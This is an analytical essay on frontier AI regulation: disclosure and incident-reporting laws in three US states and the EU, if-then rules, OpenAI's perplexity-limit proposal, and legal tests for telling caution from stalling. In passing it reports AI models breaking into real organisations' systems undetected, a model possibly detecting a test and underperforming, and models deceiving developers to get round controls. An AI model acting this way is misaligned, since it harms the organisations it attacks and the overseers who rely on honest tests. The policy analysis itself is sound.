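Casper and colleagues compared calls for evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt. The comparison fails in one important respect, because cigarette companies publicly denied a danger that their own scientists increasingly accepted, whereas Anthropic published the transcript of its model's worst incident. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Bommasani and Singer's group had cautioned in 2025 that AI companies' motives might differ from those of the tobacco industry.

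The industry is divided, however. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call. In August 2024 OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, after winning amendments, had said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Companies may also gain from warning of danger. Investors may take a warning as a sign that a product is powerful, and a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. Casado had this in mind when he warned that AI policy might end up serving established companies.

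A warning also doesn't prove that a company will act on it. METR was measuring Anthropic's faster progress in the same weeks that Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. He wanted everyone to slow down together, and a company that stopped alone might lose its lead, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a warning is sincere until the company faces a rule that would hurt its interests.

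AI companies most clearly resemble the tobacco companies in their control of the evidence. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and it decided how much of METR's work the public could read. A company may be honest about some dangers and still not disclose others.

The science is also different. By 1965 researchers had counted the deaths of smokers, but an AI catastrophe has not happened, so there are no deaths to count. AI is closer here to CFCs in 1974, when chemists had a plausible mechanism but had observed no loss of ozone. Even then, Molina and Rowland could write down the reactions by which chlorine destroys ozone. Nobody can yet do the same for the steps from a capable model to a catastrophe.

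## Rules that produce evidence and rules triggered by it

In 1974 anyone with the right instrument could measure CFCs in the air. Much of the evidence about frontier AI is harder to obtain, because it consists of companies' own test results, incident records and data on how staff use unreleased models. A government that waits for outsiders to collect this evidence may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues therefore treat ignorance about AI as a reason to pass rules now that would produce the missing evidence.

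### Why waiting may not produce the evidence

Companies have a legal reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote advice from a legal website that an engineer who emails his supervisor about a possible design fault may later "implicate the company" in court. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire, as an example of internal records hurting a company. A cautious company may therefore investigate less, so the evidence never exists. If the law requires companies to investigate and keep records, having no records becomes an offence.

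*Process regulation* covers how developers work and what they document or report, while *substantive regulation* limits what they may do. For the tin coating, a duty to publish every toxicity test would be process regulation, and a ban on using it for baby food would be substantive regulation.

The earlier figures can be used for a rough estimate of the value of a duty to disclose. Suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous, a dangerous model causes a loss of $100 million unless restricted, and restricting a model costs $8 million. The government restricts a model only if it sees signs of danger. If outsiders notice such signs in three out of ten dangerous models without disclosure, the average cost per model is 0.03 × 8 + 0.07 × 100, or $7.24 million. If disclosure raises that to nine out of ten, the average falls to 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 100, or $1.72 million. The duty is worth having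 if it costs less than about $5.5 million per model. This assumes that the signs appear before the harm, that safe models never show them, and that developers report honestly.

### What each duty would reveal

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process regulation, most of which are duties to document something. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union fully met nine of these goals and the United States fully met one, the goal of having a government AI institute. That July, the seventeen researchers who had earlier called for more evidence recommended several similar measures. The table compares the main proposals with the laws that three American states have since passed.

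| Duty | Question it would help answer | State laws that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who is building frontier AI? | New York, Illinois |
| Risk assessment before release | What harm does the developer think the model could do? | All three |
| Independent assessment | Would an outsider reach the same conclusion? | Illinois, for compliance only |
| Security documentation | Could someone steal the model? | All three |
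| Monitoring after release | How do people use the model, and whom does it hurt? | None in general |
| Incident reporting | What has already gone wrong? | All three |
| Protection for whistleblowers | What do employees know that the company has not reported? | California, Illinois |
| Protection for outside researchers | What has the company failed to look for? | None |

The gap for outside researchers is serious. To find out whether criminals could misuse a model, researchers often have to get round its safeguards, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service and puts them at risk of losing their accounts or being sued. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for people who do this in good faith and report their findings responsibly.

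The 2025 recommendations also called for outside testers to disclose who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish a bad result. Readers need these details to judge how thorough a test was.

Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. A developer whose risk assessment was much thinner than everyone else's would then have to explain why. None of the seven governments they surveyed had such a rule.

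### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) followed the vetoed SB 1047 and is much narrower. A California State Assembly committee called its approach "very light-touch". It has no shutdown requirement or state board. Large developers must publish a *framework* describing how they define dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect unreleased models from theft and use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These confidential summaries matter if AI is speeding up AI research, because the models used for it may not be on sale.

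The law also protects employees who handle safety risks. If an employee shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to her punishment, the developer must then meet a higher standard and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

New York's governor signed a frontier AI law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law closely, but it also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and pay for the office that supervises them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit. California's law does not require one, although an earlier version of the bill included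 audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. It can also conduct its own evaluations of models and, if necessary, require providers to restrict or withdraw them, which goes well beyond process regulation.

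| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Presumed to qualify over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly | None yearly, but the Commission can evaluate models |
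| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

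The penalties in California and the EU differ more than the duties do. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum for one violation is $1 million in California, or 0.005 per cent of a year's revenue, and $600 million in the EU. A company with a damaging test result could decide that hiding it was worth a $1 million fine.

The computing thresholds are crude, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Casper and colleagues defend them for process regulation, where a badly set threshold mostly means some unnecessary paperwork. In their report for Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues advised governments to be ready to replace computing power as the measure, as well as to change the threshold number. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt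 them.

### The first reports

As of early December 2026, none of the three states had yet been required to publish a summary of the incidents reported to it. California's yearly summaries begin in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Developers and members of the public can already report incidents to California through an online portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but the individual reports are confidential.

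The summaries may not contain much. Under all three laws, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve either death or injury, or harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Claude's break-ins at real organisations would probably not have qualified, since they hurt nobody, did far less than $1 billion of damage and involved no apparent concealment. Some of the most informative incidents of 2026 therefore became public because a company chose to publish them.

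If California's first summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing went wrong, what happened didn't meet the definition of an incident, or developers didn't look. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, and a state could ask for reports of any unauthorised entry into an outside system, even if it did no harm. New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to add this one without a new law.

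### Objections to process regulation

Companies complain about the cost of complying with several state laws at once. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice. The laws' texts mostly support Davis Wright Tremaine. Their main definitions are nearly identical, and a developer who meets the shortest deadline for reporting an incident also meets the others.

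Casper and colleagues add that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. That is a good answer to the objection about cost, but it also means that the laws will produce less new evidence from those developers. The laws will add the most evidence where a company has been less forthcoming, or might become so. The cost argument is stronger against audits, which need outside experts who understand frontier models.

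Companies also fear leaking secrets, sometimes reasonably, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. All three states let developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information removed and explain why. In Illinois, the auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. According to the Daily Herald, legislators clarified the audit's terms after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns, and moved its start from 2027 to 2028.

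These protections answer the objection but disadvantage the public somewhat. Illinois guarantees its own officials only a redacted copy of the audit, whereas Casper and colleagues wanted governments to see everything. The auditor may be the only outsider who can tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. The law therefore bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

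A more serious worry is that the documents will reveal little. A developer must describe how it approaches each risk, but the state laws set no minimum standard for the approach. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A developer also can't disclose a danger it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's checks missed the behaviour behind Mythos 5's break-in, so an honest summary of those checks would have omitted it. Independent testing could reveal such dangers, which is another reason to protect outside researchers.

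Reporting duties can discourage a company from looking for incidents, because the 15-day and 72-hour limits begin only when a developer learns of one. Casper and colleagues expect documentation to make developers more careful, but that effect depends on a duty to search for incidents as well as report them.

Finally, companies suspect that disclosure will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not be kept from seeing such evidence. They are right that secrecy is a poor defence against a justified rule. But a partial record can persuade people of something false. Forty incidents in a year may sound alarming, but the rate is far lower if the models were used a billion times rather than a thousand. The summaries should therefore include how much people used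 the models, which none of the state laws explicitly requires.

### If-then rules

Process regulation produces evidence but doesn't commit anyone to act on it, whereas an *if-then rule* fixes in advance which finding triggers which measure. Such a rule has to specify the finding, how to measure it, the response, and who decides whether the finding has occurred. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs specified only the response, while the FAA's indicators for spaceflight specified what to measure but included no targets or response.

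People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on a rule triggered by evidence of it. Someone who thinks AI will never help an amateur build a weapon loses little by accepting strict controls that apply only if it does. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies adopt automatic triggers, such as suspending a system after a particular pattern of incidents, and review them every three or six months.

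For now, the state laws mostly leave developers to write their own if-then rules. A large developer chooses the thresholds in its framework and decides what to do when a model crosses them. But the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. This also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that wants to weaken its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

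### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. When the company announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied on expectation, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" in a securities filing.

Acting on a forecast is sensible if the response takes time. If new security measures take six months to build, a company that waits until it observes the danger will spend six months without them. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a test result, and a company that wanted to avoid an expensive measure could predict slower progress. Anthropic wrote the threshold, held most of the evidence and made the decision. METR, for example, reviewed the company's August risk report and concluded that the report had understated the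 acceleration. A company could make its forecasts easier to judge by publishing them in advance with figures and dates.

Relying only on observations would still require judgement. Suppose a rule applied once AI progress had doubled in speed. The rule would not apply to Anthropic if the test were METR's best estimate of 1.9 times. But it would apply if the company had to show with 95 per cent confidence that the figure was below 2, because METR's range reached 2.8. An if-then rule therefore needs a burden and a standard of proof as well as a threshold.

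### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

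To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

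The measure has advantages for an if-then rule because it takes little compute, it changes gradually, and a developer can track it during training, before anyone has tested the model for dangerous skills. But human performance can't simply serve as the reference point. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did.

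Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards.

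Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objections are easy to check. Reinforcement learning or better tools can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company near the limit would have a strong reason to invest in those methods instead. The measure is also easy to game in principle. If a developer made its model give half of its probability to nonsense words, the probability of each correct word would halve and the perplexity would double. The developer could then filter out the nonsense words before using the model, which would be as capable as before.

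An independent tester with full access could catch that trick, but not the shift to other methods. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of particular skills, so that crossing any one threshold triggers a review. But more tests also mean more false alarms. If five independent tests each wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe models, together they will flag about 23 per cent. That may be acceptable if the response is a review, but not if it is a ban. The OpenAI proposal also needs someone to decide which safeguards are "adequate", which can't be determined by measuring capability.

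### A sample rule

The following hypothetical rule applies to AI hacking and includes an interim measure.

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer gives a government AI institute 30 days to test it, with its safeguards off, on a simulated company network. The institute makes 12 attempts and publishes the result.
2. If the model takes over the network in at least six attempts, or the developer refuses the test, the developer may offer the model's hacking abilities only to customers whose identity it has checked. It may not release the model for download.
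3. Within 120 days of the result, the institute compares 100 people with basic security training who use the model, with its normal safeguards on, with 100 similar people who use older tools. If the model raises the share who can break into a test network by at least 20 percentage points, the restriction continues. Otherwise it ends at once.
4. If the study is late because the developer withheld access or information, the restriction continues until the institute reports. If it is late for any other reason, the restriction ends 60 days after the deadline.
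5. The restriction ends after 18 months unless the institute repeats the comparison with the tools available by then and gets the same result. The whole rule expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

Six successes out of twelve is a fairly reliable trigger. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time would set it off in about 2 per cent of tests, while one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would set it off in more than 99 per cent. The comparison in step 3 is less precise, with a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points. The rule uses the best estimate so that neither side can win by calling the result inconclusive.

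Under step 4, whoever causes a delay bears the consequences. If the restriction always ended when the study was late, a developer could escape it by obstructing the institute. If it always continued, a government could prolong it by underfunding the institute.

The rule has weaknesses. A model might detect the test and underperform, and the institute would have to replace the network whenever its details leaked. A month's delay before each release would also burden companies, since they release models so often.

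If the rule had been in force when the AI Security Institute published its results on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes would have triggered the restriction. The institute would then have had until 31 March 2027 to find out how much the model helps a human attacker.

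## How to tell caution from stalling

The sample rule for AI hacking specifies in advance what happens if a study runs late. Most demands for study include no such terms, so someone has to judge later whether the wait has gone on too long. American courts have made such judgments for decades, mostly in cases where a federal agency keeps putting off a decision.

### The American test for unreasonable delay

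The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time" and requires courts to compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". Courts usually decide whether a delay is unreasonable using the test from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), a dispute over telephone charges.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had in effect capped AT&T's rate of return on long-distance and foreign calls at 10 per cent. In 1978 the company earned 9.89, 10.02, 10.1 or 10.22 per cent, depending on the method of calculation. Consumer groups asked the FCC in July 1979 to decide whether AT&T owed its customers refunds. The FCC collected public comments by the end of that year and then did nothing for almost five years, though it twice told a congressman to expect a staff recommendation within months.

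The judges drew six considerations from earlier cases:

1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take. The same court had earlier said that a reasonable time might be months, "occasionally a year or two, but not several years or a decade".
2. If Congress has set a timetable, or otherwise shown how fast it expects the agency to work, that helps to define what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
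4. The court should consider whether hurrying this decision would set back more important work.
5. It should also consider whom the delay harms, and how badly.
6. It does not have to find that the agency behaved improperly.

The list includes no method for weighing these considerations against each other. Gavoor and Platt (2025) call them "malleable and increasingly ineffective" and want a more structured analysis of how agencies operate and what deadlines Congress has set. An agency's best defence for a delay is usually its workload. *Agency Delay* argues that even decades of delay can be reasonable if an agency lacks the resources to do everything Congress has told it to do, because a court that speeds up one decision slows down others.

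The judges in the telephone case did not apply their own list, because the FCC promised to act soon. They kept control of the case, gave the FCC 30 days to give dates for its decisions, and required a progress report every 60 days after that.

A court can order an agency to decide without telling it what to decide. When federal energy regulators left a petition under the Endangered Species Act unanswered for more than six years, the D.C. Circuit (2004) gave them 45 days to reply.

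### Nine years of waiting on chromium

Workers encounter hexavalent chromium, a form of the metal chromium, in chrome plating, stainless steel welding and pigments. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, had limited exposure to it since 1971, but the limit came from a 1943 recommendation that did not consider cancer. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned for a much lower emergency limit. OSHA refused to issue one but agreed there was "clear evidence" that the existing limit could leave workers with an excess risk of lung cancer. It promised to propose a new limit by March 1995.

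OSHA missed that deadline and nine later ones. A risk assessment it had commissioned estimated that, of every 1,000 people who worked at the existing limit for 45 years, between 88 and 342 would die of cancer as a result. But the assessment had not allowed for smoking or asbestos, and industry groups urged OSHA to wait for a study from Johns Hopkins University that would have better data. In 1998 a federal appeals court declined to intervene, partly because of these doubts and partly because OSHA said it would propose a rule by September 1999.

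The Johns Hopkins study came out in August 2000. It had smoking records for most of the workers and found that those exposed to chromium were 2.24 times as likely to die of lung cancer as people who were not. OSHA then postponed its proposed rule until September 2001, and that December it moved the rule from "high priority" to "long-term action," with no date. At a hearing in November 2002, OSHA's lawyer admitted that a rule might take another ten or twenty years, or never come.

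In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao* (2002), the Third Circuit rejected OSHA's reasons for delaying a chromium rule. The judges weighed much the same things as the six considerations, though they did not go through them one by one. OSHA said it was still evaluating the Johns Hopkins study, and that nobody knew whether all chromium compounds were equally dangerous. The judges replied that the law required a rule based on the "best available evidence", and that waiting for an answer about pigments would "hold hostage" thousands of workers exposed to other compounds. OSHA also said it had to work out what many different industries could achieve. The judges accepted that this was hard, but noted that OSHA gave no estimate of how long it would take.

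OSHA also cited its workload. It had written rules on another carcinogen and on workplace injuries, waited for a new president's appointee, and diverted staff after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters. The judges held that these priorities could explain slow progress but not "indefinite delay". A month after the hearing, before the judges published their decision, OSHA announced that it was starting work on a rule. The judges gave the two sides 60 days of mediation to agree on a timetable and said they would impose one if the talks failed. In February 2006 OSHA set a limit roughly a tenth of the old one.

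OSHA's request to delay its chromium rule was reasonable in 1998, when it was tied to a specific study that could correct a known flaw and included a date. By 2002 the study had confirmed the danger, but the rule was further away than before. The courts were partly responsible for OSHA's hesitation. OSHA's lawyers reminded the judges that the agency had lost the benzene case for lack of evidence, and said a hurried chromium rule might fail in the same way.

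### Provisional measures in trade law

Trade law has to deal with delays that keep a product off the market. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the SPS Agreement, normally requires a government to base its restrictions on scientific evidence and a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes room for precaution when the evidence is too thin for that. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, set out four conditions that a government must meet to use it:

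- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the government bases the measure on the pertinent information available;
- it seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure but requires further study alongside it. It doesn't set a number of months for that study or a default outcome. Lang (2008) thought it was not entirely clear what would happen if a government adopted a provisional measure and then failed to seek the missing evidence.

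In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's restrictions on GM crops. Some European countries had banned crops that the EU had already approved, and the EU defended these bans under Article 5.7. A WTO panel rejected the defence in 2006. European scientists had completed risk assessments of the crops, so the panel concluded that the evidence was sufficient, even if a particular government wanted more precision.

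That reading is too strict, because a completed assessment can still be a weak one. Oliva and Zarrilli warn that one country's assessment might even prevent every other country from using Article 5.7. Vecchione, in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?*, adds that a government defending a precaution has to produce evidence that there isn't enough evidence.

The panel judged Europe's general halt on approvals under another clause of the agreement, which requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". According to the WTO (2006), the panel found that a halt had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and that there had been undue delay for 24 of the 27 products at issue. The EU denied that any halt had existed, which made the delay harder to challenge because no one could ask officials what would end a halt they said didn't exist.

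The panel considered the reason for a delay more important than its length. A government could take the time it reasonably needed to determine "with adequate confidence" whether a product met its requirements. One application, for a GM potato, had been pending for more than seven years, and the panel was not persuaded that the delay was undue. But it did not accept evolving science as grounds for a general halt, because a government can still reach a decision when the science is incomplete. If European officials wanted stricter requirements before the new labelling law was ready, they could have made them conditions of each approval.

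### Seven tests

The following questions can help reveal stalling. They are worded for a study-before-rule demand, but they work for a study-before-use demand if you replace "rule" with "use".

1. *Could any result change the demander's position?* Opponents of acid rain controls obtained ten years of research without saying which findings would lead them to vote for controls, so the research could not end the deadlock.
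2. *Has the demander specified the evidence needed?* The FAA's indicators for spaceflight had no targets, and Congress could extend the ban whatever they showed.
3. *Can anyone get that evidence without the rule?* Once nearly all Americans had absorbed lead from petrol, researchers could not find an unexposed group to compare them with. Companies may also hold the evidence themselves, as Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, point out about GM crops, and have a reason to play down the risk.
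4. *Is there a deadline, and a default if it passes?* OSHA missed ten deadlines on chromium, and each time the old limit simply stayed in force. The D.C. Circuit (2008) avoided this problem when the FCC had spent six years failing to give a legal justification for some of its telephone rules. It set a deadline and ordered that the rules would lapse the next day if the FCC had not complied. The FCC issued its justification on the day of the deadline.
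5. *Does the demander accept interim measures?* The Aspirin Foundation opposed even a warning label in 1982, so parents went on buying unlabelled aspirin while the government planned and carried out its study.
6. *Who controls the study?* In the 1970s the FCC ruled that some of AT&T's rates were unlawful but said it lacked the data to set fair ones. It gave AT&T 210 days to supply the data and let the company keep charging the unlawful rates in the meantime. One commissioner worried that asking for more detail would prolong the case, as the D.C. Circuit (1980) recalled when it found the delay unreasonable.
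7. *Does the demander apply the same standard to claims of benefit?* Congress renewed the spaceflight ban although RAND had not found that it helped companies develop standards. If only the case for a rule needs proof, a study that finds no benefit from waiting will change nothing.

The first and fourth questions matter most, because a demand for more study will prevent a decision if no finding could satisfy it and it has no deadline. The other questions help show how much harm the delay may do and how far to trust the findings. Counting how many of the questions a demand passes would therefore be misleading.

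### The tests applied to six cases

For the superintelligence statement, the third question is whether anyone can get the evidence without building the technology, and the seventh is about the claimed benefits of waiting.

| Test | Leaded petrol after 1926 | Acid rain, 1980s | Spaceflight learning period | 2024 case against SB 1047 | Baird's commission | 2025 superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
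| Could a result change the position? | Kehoe said so | Never stated | Unclear | Yes, some authors moved in 2025 | Yes | In principle |
| Evidence specified? | No | Gaps named, but not findings | Indicators without targets | No | Questions only | "Broad" consensus, with no judge |
| Obtainable without the rule or use? | Hardly | Yes | Slowly | Partly | Yes, if reviewers get access | Doubtful |
| Deadline and default? | Neither | Ten years, no default | Expiry date, repeatedly moved | Neither | Six months, no default | No deadline; ban continues |
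| Interim measures accepted? | A cap on lead, loosened in 1959 | No | Warnings and launch licences | Some, such as disclosure | Yes | No, but other AI may continue |
| Who controls the study? | Mostly industry | Government | Companies, the FAA and RAND | Developers hold much of the evidence | A mixed commission | Nobody named |
| Same standard for benefits? | Yes, engines stopped knocking | No, gaps in the cost estimates | No | Costs argued by example | Not addressed | No, assumes limited AI will be enough |

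The demand for more study of leaded petrol would have done much better on these tests in 1925, when sales were suspended and publicly funded experts had a target date. A demand that passes the tests at first may fail them a few years later, as OSHA's did on chromium.

The acid rain programme produced good evidence but gave the public no protection while it ran. The spaceflight ban gives people some protection, but it has produced little evidence that could justify lifting it.

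The case against SB 1047 combines the views of several people, who would not all be judged the same. Bommasani and colleagues wanted immediate disclosure and later revised their argument, and Newsom commissioned a study whose findings came out the next year. None of them said in 2024 what evidence would justify strict rules, or when governments should reconsider the question. Stating both would have removed most of the reason to suspect them of stalling.

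Baird's commission does best, although Congress could still ignore its report. The superintelligence statement takes the opposite side from Kehoe's position but has the same main weakness, which is that nobody has to decide by a set date whether the evidence is good enough.

### Where the tests fail

A sincere person may fail several of these tests. A scientist studying a new danger often can't say what evidence she needs, because she doesn't yet know what she will find. In 1974, for example, nobody could have named the ozone hole over Antarctica as a finding to wait for. Such a scientist can still agree to a date on which the government will decide using the evidence it has, and to some protection until then.

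A company that is skilled at stalling may pass all of these tests. Suppose again that the tin coating raises the rate of a liver disease from 1 to 1.5 in 1,000. The company offers to withdraw the coating if an independent laboratory follows 2,000 people who eat from the tins and finds at least six cases. It accepts a warning label in the meantime, agrees to stop sales if the laboratory is late, and submits its claims about food poisoning to the same scrutiny.

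With only three cases expected, the laboratory would find six or more about 8 per cent of the time, so the company would have a 92 per cent chance of keeping a harmful product on sale. The study would need to follow about 30,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant excess. A regulator should therefore ask how likely the proposed study is to detect the harm if it exists, and get the answer from someone the company doesn't pay.

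Some honest questions can't be answered by a set date. The effects of lifelong exposure to airborne lead take a lifetime to observe, and nobody knows when there will be a reliable test for superintelligence. A government can still set a date for its decision. In the chromium case, the Third Circuit quoted an earlier warning that OSHA must not let workers suffer while it "awaits the Godot of scientific certainty". But the date should leave time for competent work, because a hurried rule may take longer in the end if a court strikes it down.

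### Motive and effect

The American test lets a court end a delay without finding any impropriety. That is the right approach, because chromium workers faced the same risk whether OSHA was evasive, overworked or afraid of losing in court. Motives are also hard to prove in time. The tobacco papers took forty years to come out.

Effect here means what the terms of a demand can be expected to do, not how long the study actually took. A sound two-year study that overruns because a laboratory burns down is not stalling. The reasons for a delay also matter, as the WTO panel held, but they differ from motives because they can be checked regardless of who gives them. For example, anyone can check whether it takes six months to measure how much of a coating gets into food.

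Judging delay by its effect can be hard on an underfunded agency. But if a lack of resources always excuses delay, opponents of a rule can create the excuse by cutting the agency's budget, and if it never does, judges end up setting the agency's priorities. Congress can avoid much of this problem by writing a default into the law, so that a court doesn't have to decide which of the agency's tasks is most urgent.

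Motive does matter when a regulator has to rely on evidence she can't check. She should be more cautious about a company's unpublished tests if the company has hidden bad results before. Motive also matters for punishment, since Kessler could not have found that the tobacco companies committed fraud without considering what they knew. It may also help predict whether someone will keep a promise to decide next year, although OSHA's ten missed deadlines were enough to judge its promises by.
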